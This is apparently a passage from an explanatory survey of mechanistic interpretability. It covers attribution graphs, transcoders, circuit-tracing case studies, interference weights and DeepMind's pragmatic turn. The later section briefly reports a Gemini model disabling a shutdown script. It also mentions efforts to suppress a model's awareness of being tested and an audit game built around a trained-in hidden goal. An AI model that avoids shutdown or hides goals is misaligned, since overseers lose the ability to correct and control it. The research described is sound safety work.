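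For a prompt whose answer is "Austin", suppose that a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge is worth 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node −0.2, the total input is 3, and "say Austin" is active if 3 exceeds its threshold. (The numbers are invented.)

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They convert each node's inputs to shares of their total absolute size, here 59%, 35% and 6%. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output "Austin", then the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" carries 0.59 × 0.5, or about 29%. With all the shares in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

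$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers then drop nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers group those with similar meanings into "supernodes" by hand. Ameisen and colleagues also tried the model's own neurons as nodes, ignoring weak activations. Transcoder features scored substantially better on the team's measures of interpretability and reconstruction, though the team says neurons can still give useful results.

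#### Checking a graph

Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to test it on the original model. They increase, remove or reverse a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one set of tests, the estimated influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse in later layers, as errors compounded.

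Some of this agreement comes from the procedure itself. The intervention holds MLP outputs at preset values over a range of layers, so direct effects within that range must match the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. The interventions also keep attention patterns fixed, so they don't measure how the change would have redirected attention.

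### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Their introductory example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct association.

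In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" features and this group both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut, so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a more direct association.

To test the graph, they inhibited one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

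The strongest test used an interchange intervention on groups of features to replace the intermediate step. The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", though California does not appear in the prompt.

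Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes took a stronger intervention. Those cases are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the features, as with the gender directions that Ahmad, Joshi and Modi had to amplify.

The method also revealed that the model can plan a rhyme in advance, which the output alone does not show. Asked for a rhyming couplet, the model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them at that point and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

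### How often it works and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say their published examples are the successes. Even the successful examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues describe four main causes of failure.

The most important limitation is that the graph takes attention patterns as given, so it shows what information heads move but not why they attend where they do. On "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph contains an edge from "Sally" to the output "Sally" and little else. The induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021 also explains why the model attends to "Sally". An attribution graph for an IOI sentence would have the same gap, because the S-inhibition heads change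 where the name movers attend by acting on their queries.

Error nodes can also prevent tracing. When the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the text.

Third, a graph shows only active features, but a feature can matter because something suppressed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions turn off "can't answer" features. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

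Fourth, the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made this worse.

Labels are unreliable too, even on simple tasks. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out that it ends in 5. The researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few other subjects allow. Several of the labels they had based on ordinary text turned out to be wrong. For example, they had labeled one feature "a sum ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9".

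#### Adding attention

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the first gap four months later. If the vectors at the query and key positions are each written as a sum of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The researchers list the pairs with the largest contributions, then work out which heads carry each edge in the graph. To keep that second step manageable, they use SAE features of the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads. However, this makes interactions through the MLPs nonlinear.

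On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one kind of head attends from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that come before names. Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because their queries match a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys at "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. When they also froze the other heads' attention, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

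They also explained a multiple-choice answer in this way. Heads at the end of the prompt attend to the option whose features mark it as correct, and moving those features to a wrong option changed the model's answer. The method explains an attention score but not the competition between positions in the softmax. The prompt-specific tracing by Franco, Rohr and colleagues deals with that competition directly and needs no replacement model.

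#### Open tools and automatic labels

At first, only Anthropic could trace Claude this way. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released *Circuit-Tracer*, an open-source library that finds, displays and intervenes on feature circuits in open models. It connects to the website Neuronpedia, where users can trace circuits without writing code, and it can run small models on free online hardware. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have also jointly published replications and extensions of the method.

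Labelling the features still takes a lot of time. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that annotating the Dallas graph by hand took several days. The paper tries to automate the work by running the model on related prompts that keep a concept but vary its context, then labelling features by how their activity changes. This is closer to an experiment than reading the texts on which a feature is most active, and might catch mistakes like the one about sums.

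### Reading the weights directly

An attribution graph explains one prompt. Researchers would rather explain a model's behaviour on every prompt by reading the fixed weights between features, but many of those weights are misleading. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features. Their directions can't all be at right angles, so a feature that writes to the stream also slightly affects unrelated features. The resulting connections are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, since a connection between two features that are never active together doesn't appear in any graph.

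Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. They distinguished a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, from its helpfulness, which is how much worse the loss becomes without it.

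The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths override it, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Looking only at the largest weights would therefore have led a researcher to report a connection that does nothing useful.

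Size is therefore a poor guide to which weights matter, and effectiveness is a better one. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining model was still far too dense to read. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, which is nearly three times as many as the original model had. They conclude that a better way to score weights wouldn't help much, and that researchers need a better set of features.

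#### Training a model to be sparse

Another approach is to train transformers with sparse weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most weights to be zero during training, then used mask training to find a small circuit for each task. Each unit in such a model connects to only a few others, so its role is easier to understand.

Turner and colleagues' main result is that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off. A sparse model is also a different model, so its circuits don't explain how an existing one works. When Drori repeated the experiment, the circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to what the sparse model computes. Choosing a method by how small its circuits are at a given loss could therefore favour one whose circuits are unfaithful.

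### Is full reverse-engineering worth the cost?

Turner and colleagues describe the ambitious goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. Nanda, who co-wrote the transcoder paper and, with Heimersheim, the patching guide, now doubts that anyone will reach it. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind interpretability team announced that it had changed direction.

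Its essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says that near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach and the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. When a Gemini model disabled a script that would have shut it down, for example, the researchers could diagnose the problem from its written reasoning, without looking inside the model. They found that conflicting instructions had confused it, and after they stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

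The team's main evidence is its own year of work on SAEs. It had measured progress by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct an activation, but in hindsight couldn't say what a lower error was good for. Tests on practical tasks were more informative, and the results were mostly disappointing. The team had expected classifiers that use a few SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. SAEs were also poor at making models unlearn things. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, SAE features did no better than a simple steering vector.

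These results weaken SHIFT's case for features, but the two tests differ. In SHIFT, a person inspected each feature and removed those unrelated to the task, while a classifier trained on SAE features picks them by how well they predict the training labels. If gender predicts those labels perfectly, training does not discourage the classifier from using it. Features may be most useful where a person acts on their meaning. Similarly, the DeepMind essay calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as implicit planning, but favors a purpose-built dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

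A critic in the comments objected that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, so people who think these can reduce risk should favour them. In the essay, the team accepts part of the objection. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and the team wants some of the field to continue with it. But it argues that researchers already do more of this work than they should, because they enjoy it, and that they should check every few weeks whether it is leading anywhere.

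*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. Looking inside a model takes more effort than testing it from outside, but the pragmatic approach judges both by the same score, so the research that survives will be whatever beats the simple methods, whether or not it explains anything. The author concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

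The DeepMind team's best answer is that a task can measure understanding. In one example from the essay, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This meets the objection for questions where someone has planted the answer. It works less well for a mechanism like the IOI circuit, where no one knows the answer and the usual test is how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

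The essay does not count GPT-2 small among the settings that are useful by default, because findings in tiny models may be quirks that don't generalise. Researchers can still study it, but they need a more convincing reason. One such reason is that self-repair, first seen in the IOI circuit, also occurs in much larger models.
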